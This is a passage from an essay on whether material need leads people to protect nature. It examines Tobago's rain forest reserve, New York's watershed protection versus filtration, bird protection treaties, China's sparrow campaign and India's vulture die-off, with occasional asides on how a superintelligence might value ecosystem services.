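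The land inside the reserve was wild because the old forest was already standing, and leaving it alone was cheaper than planting another. The theory called only for trees, so Ridder's point that a plantation can often supply the same service as an old forest would have applied here too. BirdLife International lists 16 plants that grow only on Tobago. Most of them probably grow inside the reserve, where the men who wanted rain for sugar protected them without knowing it.

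### Resistance on St Vincent

The 1764 proclamation also covered St Vincent, where the plan for forest reserves collapsed. Much of the island's forest belonged in common to the people the British called Black Caribs, descendants of Indigenous islanders and escaped slaves. According to Grove, the settlement plan included plantations, smallholdings for poor white settlers and forests for the Crown, but no land for the Caribs. Colonists could cite the jurist Emmerich de Vattel, who held that people who did not cultivate land had no right to keep it. In August 1765 the commissioners complained that the Caribs claimed large woods "of which they make no use", though six months earlier the commissioners had been setting aside woods on Tobago so that nobody would clear them.

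The Caribs understood the purpose of the surveys and resisted them. At the end of the 1760s they burned one surveyor's house and took his maps and equipment. Byres hid his own half-finished maps in a field, but the Caribs found and burned them. In 1770 the government cancelled all purchases of Carib land, and after a treaty in 1773 it gave up its plans for surveys and forest reserves, at least for a time. Much of the Carib territory stayed forested without a reserve because the Caribs had kept the planters out. This lasted until the 1790s, when the British defeated them and removed them by force.

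Tobago's Indigenous people were too few to resist in this way. Pemberton notes in *Population change in Tobago, 1765-1940s* that Europeans did not recognize the Indigenous people's right to the land. The surveyors left them off the map, and within twenty years they had disappeared as a separate population.

St Vincent got a small rain reserve in 1791, at King's Hill, among sugar estates in the dry southeast. Alexander Anderson, the Scottish botanist who ran the island's botanical garden, had lobbied for it. The act reserved the hill's trees to attract "the clouds and rain". John (2022), in *King's Hill Forest Reserve, not without her challenges*, quotes a passage that names nearby landowners as the intended beneficiaries. The reserve covered only 54 acres, yet the bill took more than two years to become law. Some planters feared similar reserves on their own estates, and others wanted to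 clear the woods so that rebellious Caribs could not hide in them. The wood still stands, though at 54 acres it is far too small to have much effect on rainfall.

### How much of the theory was right

Hales was right that plants give off a great deal of water, and in some places it returns as rain. In the Amazon, the water that trees release can fall again farther inland, often more than once, so clearing a large enough area can reduce rainfall. Tobago is only about 26 miles long and 6 miles wide. A trade wind of 15 miles an hour crosses it in less than two hours, even blowing along its whole length, so most of the water from the trees ends up over the sea.

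Most of Tobago's rain comes from the ocean. The trade wind pushes damp air up the Main Ridge, where it cools and forms clouds. An early nineteenth-century essay in King's Collections' *Climate and geography* describes showers from clouds that gather on the heights. Clouds would gather there even if the ridge were bare. The wettest part of the island is also thickly wooded, largely because of the rain, so it is easy to see why people thought the trees brought the rain.

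The forest may still catch some water that would otherwise blow past. When a cloud touches trees, droplets collect on leaves and moss and drip to the ground. A blogger quoted by Global Voices describes short, gnarled trees with mossy limbs at the highest points of the ridge, where one would expect this to happen. The extra water would soak into the ridge and feed its streams, but it would not fall as rain on the cane fields.

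To see how forests affect streams, hydrologists have felled the trees in one of two similar valleys and compared the flow. The total over a year usually rises after felling, because fewer leaves return water to the air. But forest soil soaks up heavy rain and releases it slowly, so if clearing leaves the soil packed down or eroded, more water runs off in floods and less remains for the dry season. Pemberton describes an 1891 report on neighboring Trinidad, where a river at St Ann's had become dry for most of the year. Damaged soil could explain this without any change in rainfall, although the report alone is not enough to establish that it did.

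Erosion control is the benefit hydrologists would doubt least. Roots and fallen leaves hold the soil on steep slopes, so the estates below the Main Ridge probably had cleaner and steadier streams than they would have had below a bare hillside. Barbados had lost its soil and fuel, whether or not it had lost any rain, so the officials drew a useful lesson from it even though their reasoning was partly wrong.

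The British were mistaken that trees brought showers, but the belief still led them to leave a mountain ridge forested. By contrast, the Algonquian hunters who believed that properly treated animals came back in new bodies had little reason to spare any. Both groups acted on what they thought they depended on, which was only partly what they did depend on. Some of the protection that seems to come from need therefore comes from error, and better knowledge could remove it. A superintelligence that understood trade winds would not keep a forest to attract rain, even if it wanted to grow sugar.

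### After sugar

When Britain was preparing to end slavery, the planters used the forest law to argue for restricting how much land freed Africans could hold. They said freed people would ignore the law and settle wherever they liked. Pemberton, in *Wealth, poverty and the environment in 17th-20th-century Tobago*, thinks the planters really wanted to keep labor cheap. It is hard to disagree, given how earlier planters had felt about the reserve.

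Tobago's sugar industry collapsed after the firm of Gillespie and Company failed in 1884, and small farmers bought much of the estates' land. In 1887 a forestry expert named Hooper reported that the reserve was still largely intact. The large estates had extended far into the woods in their best years, and he thought the forest had since become more compact. The need to water the planters' cane was fading, but nobody had rushed to clear the ridge.

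Trinidad and Tobago, by then a single colony, set up a forestry department in 1901 to protect the water supply, the climate, and the plants and animals, and to produce timber. Many forests in southern Trinidad were still lost once companies began looking for oil there. The government leased large parts of its new reserves to them, and by 1926 they had stripped 994 acres from just one. The Main Ridge was not part of the oil rush, so its survival is weak evidence that the colony would have protected a forest at much cost to itself.

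People on Tobago found their own uses for the reserve. After emancipation, estate workers hunted agouti and other game to add to their low wages. Hunters' customs include pouring rum at the foot of a great tree and asking their ancestors for a good hunt and a safe return. Later the forest attracted birdwatchers and other tourists. In 2020 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, made northeast Tobago a biosphere reserve (McCoon, 2020, *Northeast Tobago named a UNESCO ‘Man and the Biosphere Reserve’*). The old rain reserve is the largest of its most protected areas.

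For the anniversary in 2026, officials unveiled a replica of the 1776 ordinance. In 103FM's *1776 Ordinance Replica unveiled at Main Ridge Forest Reserve* (2026), Chief Secretary Farley Augustine speaks mainly of pride that a small island had led the world. One man wrote online that the forest had been his home, and a tour guide thanked everyone who keeps it protected for future generations. But the old theory about rain persisted. In a re-enactment of the supposed parliamentary debate of 1776, the student playing Jenyns said, "Remove the forest, lose the rain." UNESCO also describes the ridge as encouraging rainfall. In September, the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian's *Tobago faces drought as heat and unreliable rainfall squeeze T&T* (2026) reported that drought was developing. The forest evidently does not guarantee rain, though one dry year cannot settle whether it encourages it.

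The reserve has lasted more than a century beyond the sugar planters' need for it, but it has always had a material use. It protects Tobago's main source of water, much as protected land does for New York City, and visitors now bring in money. In the decades between sugar and tourism, it probably also helped that the boundary already existed, so nobody had to justify creating a reserve, and that the land was steep, so few people had a strong reason to abolish it.

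## New York's protected water sources

The officials who reserved Tobago's ridge expected its trees to bring rain. More than a century later, the politicians who wanted to save New York State's mountain forests mostly made the more modest claim that forests soak up rain and release it slowly into rivers. They wrote one of the strictest forest laws in the world. In 1997, New York City acted on a similar idea when it agreed to protect the land around its reservoirs instead of building a filtration plant. That agreement is probably the most cited case of people preserving nature because they need what it supplies.

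### Land that nobody was using

In 1885 the New York legislature created the Forest Preserve, declaring that the state would forever keep its land in the Adirondacks and the Catskills, two mountain regions north of New York City, as wild forest. The state had acquired most of this land from owners who stopped paying their taxes. The preserve included the Catskills because Ulster County gave the state land there to settle a debt for back taxes. New York City now gets most of its water from the Catskills, though a state commission had thought that the streams there mattered only locally.

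The state went on selling land and timber from the preserve. In 1894, the New York Board of Trade and Transportation, a business group, issued a pamphlet asking the state's constitutional convention to ban such sales. Protect the Adirondacks' *Exploration of Forever Wild* (2023) reproduces the pamphlet's proposed wording. David McClure, a delegate from New York City, brought a similar amendment to the floor late in the session, and the delegates spent two hours on it. Joseph Choate, the convention's president, called it the only question that justified holding a convention, according to the New York State Bar Association (2020).

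McClure's speech, printed in the *Revised Record of the Constitutional Convention of the State of New York* (1900), began with tired city people's need for rest and sick people's need for mountain air. He then spent much longer on "actual physical wants". He said the Hudson was sometimes too low for large steamboats to reach their wharves at Troy, and that without boats the railroads would have no competition. New York City would outgrow its reservoirs in the nearby Croton valley and need Adirondack water to drink. It would also need water to put out fires, and insurers had insured $2 billion of property there.

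Another delegate, from Glens Falls, had just walked across the Hudson without wetting his feet, and said a local lumber company had given up water power for steam. He told supporters of the state's canals that they had to vote for the amendment. Mereness, who had crossed the Adirondacks with a skiff and a pack, clearly loved the forest but ranked its water far above its value as a health resort. Forbes, who called the region "the sanitarium of the rich", was less convinced. He pointed out that the Hudson is tidal as far as Troy, so that stretch of the river might not need the Adirondacks.

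Almost all the speakers cited water as a reason to protect the land, and it probably decided the matter. But the state was giving up little by protecting it. Farms had failed at that elevation, and McClure reminded the delegates that the land had cost the state nothing. Another delegate valued it at $5 to $10 an acre, or more beside a pretty pond. The state owned about 760,000 acres in the two regions, so at those prices the whole preserve was worth $4 million to $8 million, less than half of what the state had spent on its Capitol.

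### Why the law was so strict

Under the clause, the preserve "shall be forever kept as wild forest lands", and no one may sell, remove or destroy the timber. Protecting the rivers did not require a rule that strict, since careful loggers could have thinned the trees without much harm to the streams. The Adirondack Council's *One Hundred and Thirty Years Later* recounts that the act creating the Adirondack Park, passed two years before the clause, listed a future timber supply among the park's purposes, along with people's health or pleasure and preserving the headwaters of the chief rivers.

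The delegates rejected logging mainly because they did not trust loggers or the officials who supervised them. McClure said a lumberman destroys fifty trees for each one he takes. The state had accused one company of stealing $225,000 worth of timber and settled for $10,000. The delegates would not let the state sell firewood to campers, in case thieves took advantage. They also added the word "destroyed" because of a dam on the Beaver River, which had drowned thousands of acres of forest to store water for mills. The official who promoted the dam had won the contract to build it, and later used the water to float logs to his own sawmill.

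The delegates would have worried more about private forest if they had cared only about rivers, because the state owned just a fifth of the 3.6 million acres of forest in northern New York. Forbes and another delegate proposed tax relief for owners who kept their trees. The convention voted the proposal down, partly because some delegates thought it a gift to large landowners, although McClure hoped the legislature would buy the remaining forest later. The clause also did nothing for animals, which the forest did not need in order to hold water. Mereness said the moose and the beaver were already gone and he expected hunters to shoot the last deer.

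Voters approved the new constitution in 1894. Two years later, they rejected timber production on state lands by 710,505 votes to 321,486, according to Ballotpedia's *New York Forest Preserve, Amendment 1 (1896)*. 50 Constitutions reports that the clause now makes an exception for water, letting the legislature use up to 3 percent of the preserve for reservoirs that supply towns and canals.

Congress wrote water into federal forest law soon afterward, but it kept timber too.

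| Year | Law | Purposes named |
|---|---|---|
| 1892 | New York's Adirondack Park act | Health or pleasure, headwaters of the chief rivers, future timber |
| 1894 | New York's "forever wild" clause | None stated |
| 1897 | Federal act on the forest reserves | Protecting the forest, favorable water flows, a continuous supply of timber |
| 1911 | Weeks Act, for buying forest land | Regulating the flow of navigable rivers |

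The 1911 wording is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Many supporters of the Weeks Act wanted to save the scenery of New England and the southern Appalachians, but lawyers in Congress doubted that the Constitution let the government buy land for that. Because the Constitution did give Congress power over commerce, including shipping on rivers, supporters had to argue for protecting rivers, whatever their own motives.

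The needs McClure described have mostly disappeared. New York City built its new reservoirs in the Catskills and never drew on the Adirondack lakes, while trains and trucks took over most of the canals' freight. The Forest Preserve has still grown to nearly 3 million acres, about a tenth of the state. Hikers and summer cabin owners now defend it, and anyone who wants to weaken the clause has to win a statewide vote.

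### Filter the water or protect the land

New York City's modern agreement began with a 1989 rule from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which required every public supplier of water from lakes and rivers to filter it or meet stricter standards at the source. To avoid filtering, a city had to keep bacteria and cloudiness below set limits. It also had to show that it controlled activities that might pollute the water, through owning the land or through formal agreements, according to the Watershed Agricultural Council, a nonprofit that works with farmers above the city's reservoirs.

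Suburbs had polluted the water in the Croton valley, so New York planned to filter that supply. The Catskill and Delaware reservoirs farther north provide about 90 percent of the city's water, and in 1993 the city obtained a first waiver that let it leave this water unfiltered. To keep the waiver, it proposed strict controls on land use upstream, which infuriated the people who lived there. The city had evicted whole villages to build its reservoirs, and many residents' parents or grandparents had lost their homes.

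The city therefore had to bargain. A farmer beside a Catskill stream had little reason to pay for a fence to keep his cows out of water that people in Brooklyn would drink. Under the 1997 agreement, the city paid for fences and bridges on farms, repaired septic tanks, upgraded sewage plants and gave money to local businesses. It also promised to make purchase offers to the owners of 355,000 acres, according to UC Davis' *New York City*. Ecosystem Marketplace's *Ecosystem Services in the New York City Watershed* (2006) reported that by 2006 the city had bought 70,000 acres and the program was bringing the region about $100 million a year.

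The New York City Department of Environmental Protection's *The Future of Filtration Avoidance* (2026) gives more recent totals. The city has spent or committed about $2.9 billion since the mid-1990s. It has protected more than 190,000 acres, or more than 400,000 counting land protected by the state and private conservation groups. It has also paid for work on more than 7,100 septic systems and over 50 sewage plants. Farms covering 128,000 acres have plans to keep waste out of the water.

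### What a filtration plant would cost

Ecosystem Marketplace put the cost of a filtration plant for the Catskill and Delaware water at about $6 billion to build and $250 million a year to run, compared with about $1.5 billion for protecting the watershed. The economists Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal made the comparison famous in *Nature* in 1998. From similar figures, they calculated that the city was earning 90 to 170 percent a year on its investment in protection.

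The cost of the plant limits what the land's cleaning service can be worth to the city. Borrowing $6 billion at 5 percent would cost the city $300 million a year in interest, and running the plant would add $250 million, for a total of $550 million a year. A city that wants clean water as cheaply as possible will spend at most that much on protection that makes the plant unnecessary, even though its people would die without water. The land above these reservoirs covers about a million acres, so the limit averages $550 an acre each year.

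Protection has cost roughly $100 million a year, well below this ceiling. If engineers learned to build and run the plant for a tenth of the price, the ceiling would drop to $55 million a year. The city would then save money by filtering, even though the land would clean the water as well as before and New Yorkers would need just as much of it. A superintelligence that could build machinery very cheaply would have similarly low ceilings on what protection was worth to it, even for the services it did need.

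The ceiling may be higher than the 1990s estimates. In 2006 Ecosystem Marketplace expected the plant for the smaller Croton supply to cost half a billion dollars, but it cost $3.4 billion, according to Grist. The ceiling also covers only the service that a filtration plant replaces. The plant does not collect rain or slow a flood, so replacing those services would cost extra.

### Sagoff's parable

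The philosopher Mark Sagoff attacked the usual version of this story, which he called the "Catskills parable", in *On the value of natural ecosystems* (2002). In that version, pollution had damaged the land's ability to purify water, and the city paid to restore it because that cost less than building a filtration plant.

Sagoff told Ecosystem Marketplace that the water had never been in danger. He said it met the standards before the agreement and that the city protected land to satisfy the EPA. He also doubted that the forest purifies the water. Rain is close to distilled water when it falls, so the land is more likely to add impurities than remove them. Deer, beavers and hundreds of other species leave droppings in the woods, and the city has used chlorine to kill the germs from them since the 1920s. In his 2008 essay, Sagoff added that New Yorkers are really paying for dams, tunnels and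 pipes, since nature supplies far more water than they can use.

William Harding, a biologist who ran the state council overseeing the agreement, disagreed with Sagoff. He told Ecosystem Marketplace that rain carries acid and mercury, and that soil removes germs. In the city's own studies, germs traveled no more than 150 feet through soil. He also thought Sagoff had missed the point of prevention, because water that is safe now may not be safe in ten years. Albert Appleton, who ran the city's water system when the program began, defends the program in *How New York City Used an Ecosystem Services Strategy*, arguing that a good environment produces good water.

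In *L'économie au secours de la biodiversité ?*, Laurans and Aoubid (2012) reexamined the documents and took a position between the two sides. They found no significant decline in the Catskill water during the 1990s, but growing pressure on it from new houses and more intensive farming. The city worked out the filtration plant's exact cost only after deciding not to build it. It did not need the figure earlier because the plant would clearly cost far more than protecting the watershed. In their view, the law determined most of the decision, and economic analysis mainly justified it afterward.

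Sagoff seems right that the rule prompted the land purchases. The city had served unfiltered water for almost 150 years without buying land on this scale, and it started when it would otherwise have had to build a plant costing billions. The motives were still material, because the rule existed to prevent disease and the city wanted to save money. But New Yorkers' need for clean water had not been enough by itself to make the city buy so much land.

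He is less convincing on whether the land was in danger, because suburbs had already harmed the water supply in the Croton valley. But that harm came mainly from leaking septic tanks and dirty streets. Much of the benefit people credit to the Catskill forest comes from the absence of houses, and much of the city's money went to sewage plants, which are machinery. As on Tobago, the forest's least disputable service is erosion control, because the Catskills are steep and their soil washes away easily.

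### How wild the land has to be

Clean water does not require a wilderness. City workers raised thousands of trees in nurseries and planted them around the early Catskill reservoirs. The Watershed Agricultural Council's *Where Public Tap Water Begets Wilderness* (2015) reports that the city has since found it can allow boating and hiking in some places it had closed, and that the state permits some logging. Owners of more than 60,000 acres have forest management plans, which can include cutting timber. The scientists who advised the city in 2026 thought that land along streams, on floodplains and in wetlands did the most good per acre, and they wanted the city to judge the program less by total acreage.

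Some wildlife makes the water harder to keep clean. The department has found that the fecal bacteria in its streams and reservoirs come mostly from wild animals and only rarely from people. Since 1993 it has managed the waterbirds at Kensico Reservoir, the last stop for most of the water before treatment, and it says it could not otherwise meet the federal limit on bacteria. Dead leaves and other organic matter from forests and wetlands are also a problem because they react with chlorine to form chemicals that the EPA limits.

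The 1997 agreement added a mixture of woods, farms and small towns to the protected land. The state's Forest Preserve in the Catskills is much wilder, since logging is banned there, but the state had protected it a century before the agreement. Wild species live in much of the added land, and developers might otherwise have built on it, but the water supply depends on few of those species.

### The waiver in 2026

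New York City disinfects its Catskill and Delaware water with chlorine and ultraviolet light but does not filter it. The city pledged $1 billion to obtain its current ten-year filtration waiver, granted in 2017, according to WAMC's *New York City Receives Waiver To Protect Upstate Water Sources* (2017). The next decision is due in 2027. The city began formal talks with the state health department in 2026, as it announced in *Leading Scientists say New York City On Track*. That July, a state official told local representatives about coming public meetings on the waiver, according to the Catskill Watershed Corporation's *Board Minutes* (2026).

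The scientific advisers think the city can keep its waiver for now but will very probably need filtration or something equivalent in the long run. Their main worry is the chemicals that form when chlorine reacts with organic matter. One group of these chemicals exceeded the legal limit at a testing site in late 2021 and early 2022, after heavy rain fell on snow. The city kept its waiver, but the margin is small. Climate change will probably bring more storms that wash organic matter out of the forest, and the EPA may require more chlorine in the pipes. The city is already working on a preliminary design for a filtration plant.

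No one yet knows what the city would do with the land once it had the plant. The Croton supply already has one, but it is a poor test because suburbs had spoiled much of that valley before the plant was built. In the Catskills, the state constitution would still protect the Forest Preserve, and the 1997 agreement requires the city to keep the land it bought permanently undeveloped. The city could more easily cut its payments to farmers and other landowners. It would have some reason to continue them, since a plant works better with fairly clean water, but they would no longer save it billions of dollars.

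## Birds that eat pests and carcasses

Farmers have rarely had figures for how much wild animals help them, whereas New York City's engineers can test the city's water every day and work out what a filtration plant would cost. A bird that eats caterpillars in June may eat cherries in July, and nobody can see how many caterpillars there would have been without it. Governments have still tried to protect birds because they are useful. People in China and India found out how useful some birds were only after losing them.

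### Two lists of birds

In March 1902, diplomats from eleven European states signed the *Convention for the Protection of Birds Useful to Agriculture* in Paris. Their governments agreed to work toward a complete ban on killing the birds on a first list, most of which eat insects. That list includes swallows, warblers, woodpeckers, starlings and storks, as well as most owls, which eat mice. A second list names harmful birds that governments could leave unprotected, such as eagles, ospreys, most falcons, herons, pelicans and magpies.

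The service motive is unusually clear because the final wording covers only the useful birds on the first list. An earlier wording would have banned killing nearly all birds between March and mid-September, except game and harmful species. The change removed this proposed protection from birds that neither helped nor hurt farmers.

The second list shows that the same motive can also lead people to harm wildlife. Ospreys and cormorants do little to crops, but they eat fish, and the convention let governments exempt birds that were a nuisance to anglers and hunters. The list begins with the bearded vulture, which lives mostly on the bones of dead animals. People in the Alps had wiped it out there by the early twentieth century because they believed it carried off lambs. That belief was mistaken, like the belief about rain that saved a forest on Tobago. The house sparrow, which eats both grain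 and insects, is on neither list.

The *Convention for the Protection of Birds Useful to Agriculture* (1902) took effect in December 1905, according to ECOLEX, but enforcement was patchy. Pittet (1930), in *Comment la France applique la Convention de 1902*, reports that a French senator asked the agriculture minister why several regions still tolerated catching larks in nets, which the convention forbade.

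### Counting what birds eat

In 1885 the US Department of Agriculture began to pay for research into what birds ate, so that useful birds could be told from harmful ones. This work became known as economic ornithology. Its scientists collected dead birds, opened their stomachs and sorted the contents, which included seeds, beetles, mice and chickens.

C. Hart Merriam, who led the work, used it in 1886 to attack a Pennsylvania law that paid people to kill hawks, owls, weasels and minks. By his count, the state had spent about $90,000 in a year and a half on 128,571 dead animals and had saved poultry worth $1,875. He assumed that each animal would have eaten 1,000 mice a year, or the equivalent in insects, and that each mouse cost a farmer 2 cents. On those assumptions, each predator was worth $20 a year, or $30 over the eighteen months, so the state had lost another $3.9 million.

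Merriam was probably right that the law was foolish, but he was far too confident in his figure. He guessed the number of mice and the damage each one did. He also assumed that every mouse a hawk didn't catch would live to eat grain, when many would have starved or been eaten by foxes. Stomach contents show what a bird eats, but not how much smaller the harvest would be without it.

His colleague A. K. Fisher examined about 2,700 stomachs and concluded in 1893 that only six of the country's 73 kinds of hawk and owl were harmful. Bird lovers gladly repeated such findings to farmers, which fits Simpson's account of how conservationists choose their arguments. But the findings also gave the government reasons to kill animals, and Merriam's agency later poisoned wolves, coyotes and prairie dogs on behalf of ranchers.

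### Ducks, hats and the 1916 treaty

Hunters did much of the work to get migratory birds protected in North America. By 1900 commercial hunters were shipping ducks and shorebirds to city markets in huge numbers, and many people shot the birds in spring as they flew to their breeding grounds. A state that stopped its own hunters mostly saved ducks for hunters in the next state, so sportsmen wanted Congress to act. The first bill, in 1904, covered only game birds. Gun and ammunition makers later paid for a lobbying group, and the law Congress passed in 1913 also covered insect-eating birds, which gave members from farm states a reason to support it.

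Opponents of the feather trade had other concerns, mostly its cruelty and the loss of beauty. Plume hunters shot egrets at their nests, when the feathers were finest, and left the chicks to starve. Here the people with a material use for birds, as a source of feathers, were the ones killing them. In 1896 two Boston women, Harriet Hemenway and Minna Hall, began persuading their friends to stop wearing feathered hats, and founded the Massachusetts Audubon Society.

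After two federal judges held that Congress had no power to pass the 1913 law, the government sought a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, because a treaty could give Congress that power. According to the official text of the *Convention between the United States and Great Britain* (1916), the two sides signed it on August 16, 1916, and the Senate approved it thirteen days later. The preamble, which the Parliament of Canada reproduces, describes many of the birds as valuable for food or for destroying insects that attack forests and crops. Its stated aim is to save birds that are "either useful to man or are harmless".

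Because the treaty also covers "harmless" birds, it protects some that nobody needed. It protects puffins, gulls and herons all year, though few farmers could have named any benefit they got from puffins.

| Birds | 1902 convention | 1916 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Swallows, warblers, woodpeckers | Protected as useful | No hunting |
| Most owls | Protected as useful | Left out |
| Herons | Several kinds listed as harmful | No hunting |
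| Eagles and most falcons | Listed as harmful | Left out |
| Ducks and geese | Mostly exempt as game | Hunting for at most three and a half months a year |

Usefulness alone did not decide which birds the American treaty covered. It left out owls, though Fisher had found nearly all of them useful, and it included herons, which usefulness gave no reason to protect. Food and insect control probably won votes that beauty alone would not have. But hunters also wanted their sport, and the treaty's supporters had too many motives for anyone to say that it would have failed without the material ones. Neither agreement required anyone to keep the marshes and hedges where the birds lived.

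The Supreme Court upheld the treaty in 1920. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that nothing in the Constitution forced the government to sit by while people destroyed "the protectors of our forests and our crops".

### After insecticides

Farmers already had some chemical insecticides in Merriam's time, and after 1945 they could buy DDT, which was cheap and killed almost any insect. A farmer with a sprayer no longer needed to know which birds ate weevils. Economic ornithology had been fading for some time before DDT went on sale. In 1939 the federal government moved the agency that had done the work from the Department of Agriculture to the Department of the Interior, which runs the national parks.

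Insecticides were an imperfect substitute for birds, because insects evolved resistance and the sprays also killed wild bees that pollinate crops. They still removed much of the case for protecting birds as pest control, yet protection grew. The *International Convention for the Protection of Birds* (1950), which replaced the 1902 agreement between European governments, stated that all birds should "as a matter of principle" be protected. When DDT began killing birds, Rachel Carson named her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, after the birdsong that people would miss. In 1972 an agreement with Mexico extended US protection to the eagles, hawks and owls that the 1916 treaty had left out.

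The treaty is still in force. In *The Migratory Bird Treaty Centennial*, an article for the hunters' conservation group Ducks Unlimited, Schmidt calls it the cornerstone of migratory bird management. The American law that carries it out lists more than 800 species, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *Convention for the Protection of Migratory Birds*. Canada passed a new act in 1994, and the Mulroney Institute's *Canada-US Convention Protecting Migratory Birds* also notes an amendment in 1999. The amended treaty cites birds' spiritual and aesthetic value as well as their value as food.

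The bird agreements therefore do well on the third test, since protection spread to more species even as the need shrank. This may be partly because laws are easier to keep than to pass and hunters still eat ducks, but neither reason would explain why governments extended protection to hawks.

### China's campaign against sparrows

In 1955 farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain, and he put sparrows on a list of four pests for the country to eliminate, along with flies, mosquitoes and rats. Few people defended the other three, which spread disease, but biologists defended the sparrow. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that sparrows live mostly on grain in winter but eat many insects in spring and summer. Insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of a fledgling's food. The biologist Zhu Xi reminded the government that Frederick the Great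 of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered insect outbreaks and had to import new ones.

Mao went ahead with the campaign against sparrows in 1958. Millions of people smashed eggs, tore down nests and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. When the Polish embassy in Beijing refused to let the crowds in, people surrounded it and drummed for two days, and the staff had to clear away the dead sparrows with shovels. The campaign killed about two billion sparrows in two years. Insects then stripped the leaves from trees in many cities. Scientists protested again, and in March 1960 Mao replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests.

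By then China was in a famine that killed an estimated 16.5 to 45 million people between 1959 and 1961. Historians had long suspected that killing the sparrows made it worse. Nobody had recorded where sparrows lived, so to test this, Frank and colleagues used modern birdwatchers' sightings and data on climate and land to score how well each county suits sparrows. They then checked whether harvests fell further after 1958 in the more suitable counties than elsewhere. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between counties and of anything that affected all of them equally. The harvest figures for 610 rural counties came from local histories compiled decades later, when officials had less reason to exaggerate.

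From 1958 to 1961, a county whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) lost an extra 5.3 percent of its rice and 8.7 percent of its wheat. Harvests of sweet potatoes, which grow underground where locusts do less damage, rose in the same counties. Officials expected fewer sparrows to mean more grain, so they collected more of it from the places where the harvest had fallen most. In 1960, a county with the higher score had 3.3 extra deaths per 1,000 people, on top of an already high average of 33.9. Frank and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the lost crops and nearly two million deaths to the killing of sparrows.

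Losing sparrows could do a lot of damage even though they were only some of the animals that ate crop pests. Frank and colleagues checked this with a standard model of predators and prey, in which a normal number of predators eats insects exactly as fast as the insects breed. If insects with no predators would multiply tenfold in a season, losing a tenth of the predators leaves a tenth of that growth rate unchecked, and by the end of the season there are 10^0.1, or about 1.26, times as many insects. Losing a fifth leaves 1.58 times as many. Because the surviving insects breed too, even a small drop from the normal number of predators can do a lot of harm, unlike in the invented forest, where the last hectares were the least valuable.

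The death toll is less certain than the crop losses. Frank and colleagues had no county records of sparrows or insects, so they had to infer the link between them. When they pooled the years 1958 to 1961 and used the full range of scores, the standard error of the effect on deaths was larger than the effect itself. The increase in deaths was clearer when they compared counties above the middle score with those below it. They also doubt that the loss of sparrows would have killed so many people without the government's grain collections, so the two million deaths should be attributed to both policies.

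VoxDev, a website about development economics, points out that the idea behind the campaign was not obviously irrational. China started the campaign because it needed grain, so an AI that did not need grain would not have started it.

### India's vultures

Indian farmers relied on vultures to dispose of dead cattle. Hindus do not eat cows, and Muslims do not eat animals that die without halal slaughter, so farmers left many carcasses in the open. A group of vultures could strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes, and their stomach acid killed most of the bacteria. India may once have had more than 50 million vultures.

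A patent on diclofenac, a common painkiller, expired in the early 1990s, and Indian companies began making the drug cheaply. Farmers started giving it to their cattle in about 1994. It was safe for people and cows, but vultures that ate a treated carcass died of kidney failure within weeks. More than 95 percent of the vultures disappeared within a few years, and a few thousand remain. Scientists did not identify diclofenac as the cause until 2004. Before then, people blamed an unknown disease, pesticides or poisoning by Western countries.

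Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, compared Indian districts much as the sparrow study compared counties, using maps of where the three affected species had lived and death records from 153 districts from 1988 to 2005. Before 1994, death rates followed similar trends in districts with good and poor vulture habitat. Afterward, they rose in the districts with good habitat. By 2000 to 2005, the gap had widened by 0.48 deaths per 1,000 people a year, or 4.7 percent of the national death rate. Frank and Sudarshan estimate the toll at 104,386 deaths a year. At $665,000 per life, an official-style value for reducing risk in India, the loss is $69.4 billion a year.

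Other evidence fits this explanation. The increase was larger in districts with more livestock, and so more carcasses. Without vultures, carrion feeds dogs and rats, which leave rotting flesh behind and spread disease. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. In towns in districts well suited to vultures, the water came to hold less oxygen and more than twice as many fecal bacteria. The evidence on dogs is weaker because India did not count strays systematically until 2012.

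The estimate depends heavily on how one allows for other changes. Without separate trends for each state, the increase is 1.26 deaths per 1,000 instead of 0.48. In a larger sample of 324 districts, with state trends, it is 0.26 and could be zero, although the result for towns holds up. The official records also miss about half of all deaths. The 153 districts had 430 million people, so an increase of 0.48 per 1,000 would be about 206,000 deaths. The published toll therefore seems to count only about half the population. An increase in deaths is likely, but its exact size is much less certain than the published estimate implies.

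Replacing the vultures would have been far cheaper than losing them, but a substitute limits the loss only if people use it. Frank and Sudarshan calculate that machines to dispose of the 30 million cows that die in India each year would cost about $768 million annually, roughly a ninetieth of the estimated damage. New York would have built its filtration plant if it had to, but India had hardly any carcass disposal machines even in 2020. One in Delhi stood idle for years because farmers did not bring their dead animals to it, whereas vultures fly to the carcass.

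### Bats and insecticide

Bats in the United States have suffered a similar decline from white-nose syndrome, a disease caused by an invasive fungus. It kills 73 percent of the bats it infects on average, according to Healio's *Study links declining bat population to more than 1000 infant deaths* (2024). Frank (2024), in *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions*, found that farmers in affected counties used 31.1 percent more insecticide and that infant deaths there rose 7.9 percent, or by 1,334. Marx-Stoelting, Tralau and colleagues (2025), in *Bats, bugs, and babies*, object that Frank never tested whether infant deaths rose where insecticide use did. A University of Chicago summary reports that each 1 percent increase in insecticide use raised infant mortality by 0.25 percent, but dividing 7.9 by 31.1 gives the same figure, so it may not come from a separate test. Marx-Stoelting and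 colleagues also say that the disease's arrival date was uncertain and that the effect in most individual years could have been zero. The evidence is therefore stronger for the increase in insecticide use than for the increase in infant deaths.

### Needs that people discover too late

China needed sparrows and India needed vultures, but this did not stop people from killing the birds until the harm appeared. Indian farmers gave their cows a painkiller without knowing that it would poison the vultures that ate the carcasses. China's biologists knew what sparrows ate, but Mao, who would not go hungry if the harvest failed, did not believe it mattered and ordered the sparrows killed.

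Before people recognized that they needed sparrows and vultures, the birds survived much as the !Kung's game did, because people had no strong reason to kill more of them or no effective way to do it. A superintelligence would probably understand such dependencies better than Mao did, so if it depended on living things, it would be less likely to destroy them by accident. It would also know which species it could safely do without.

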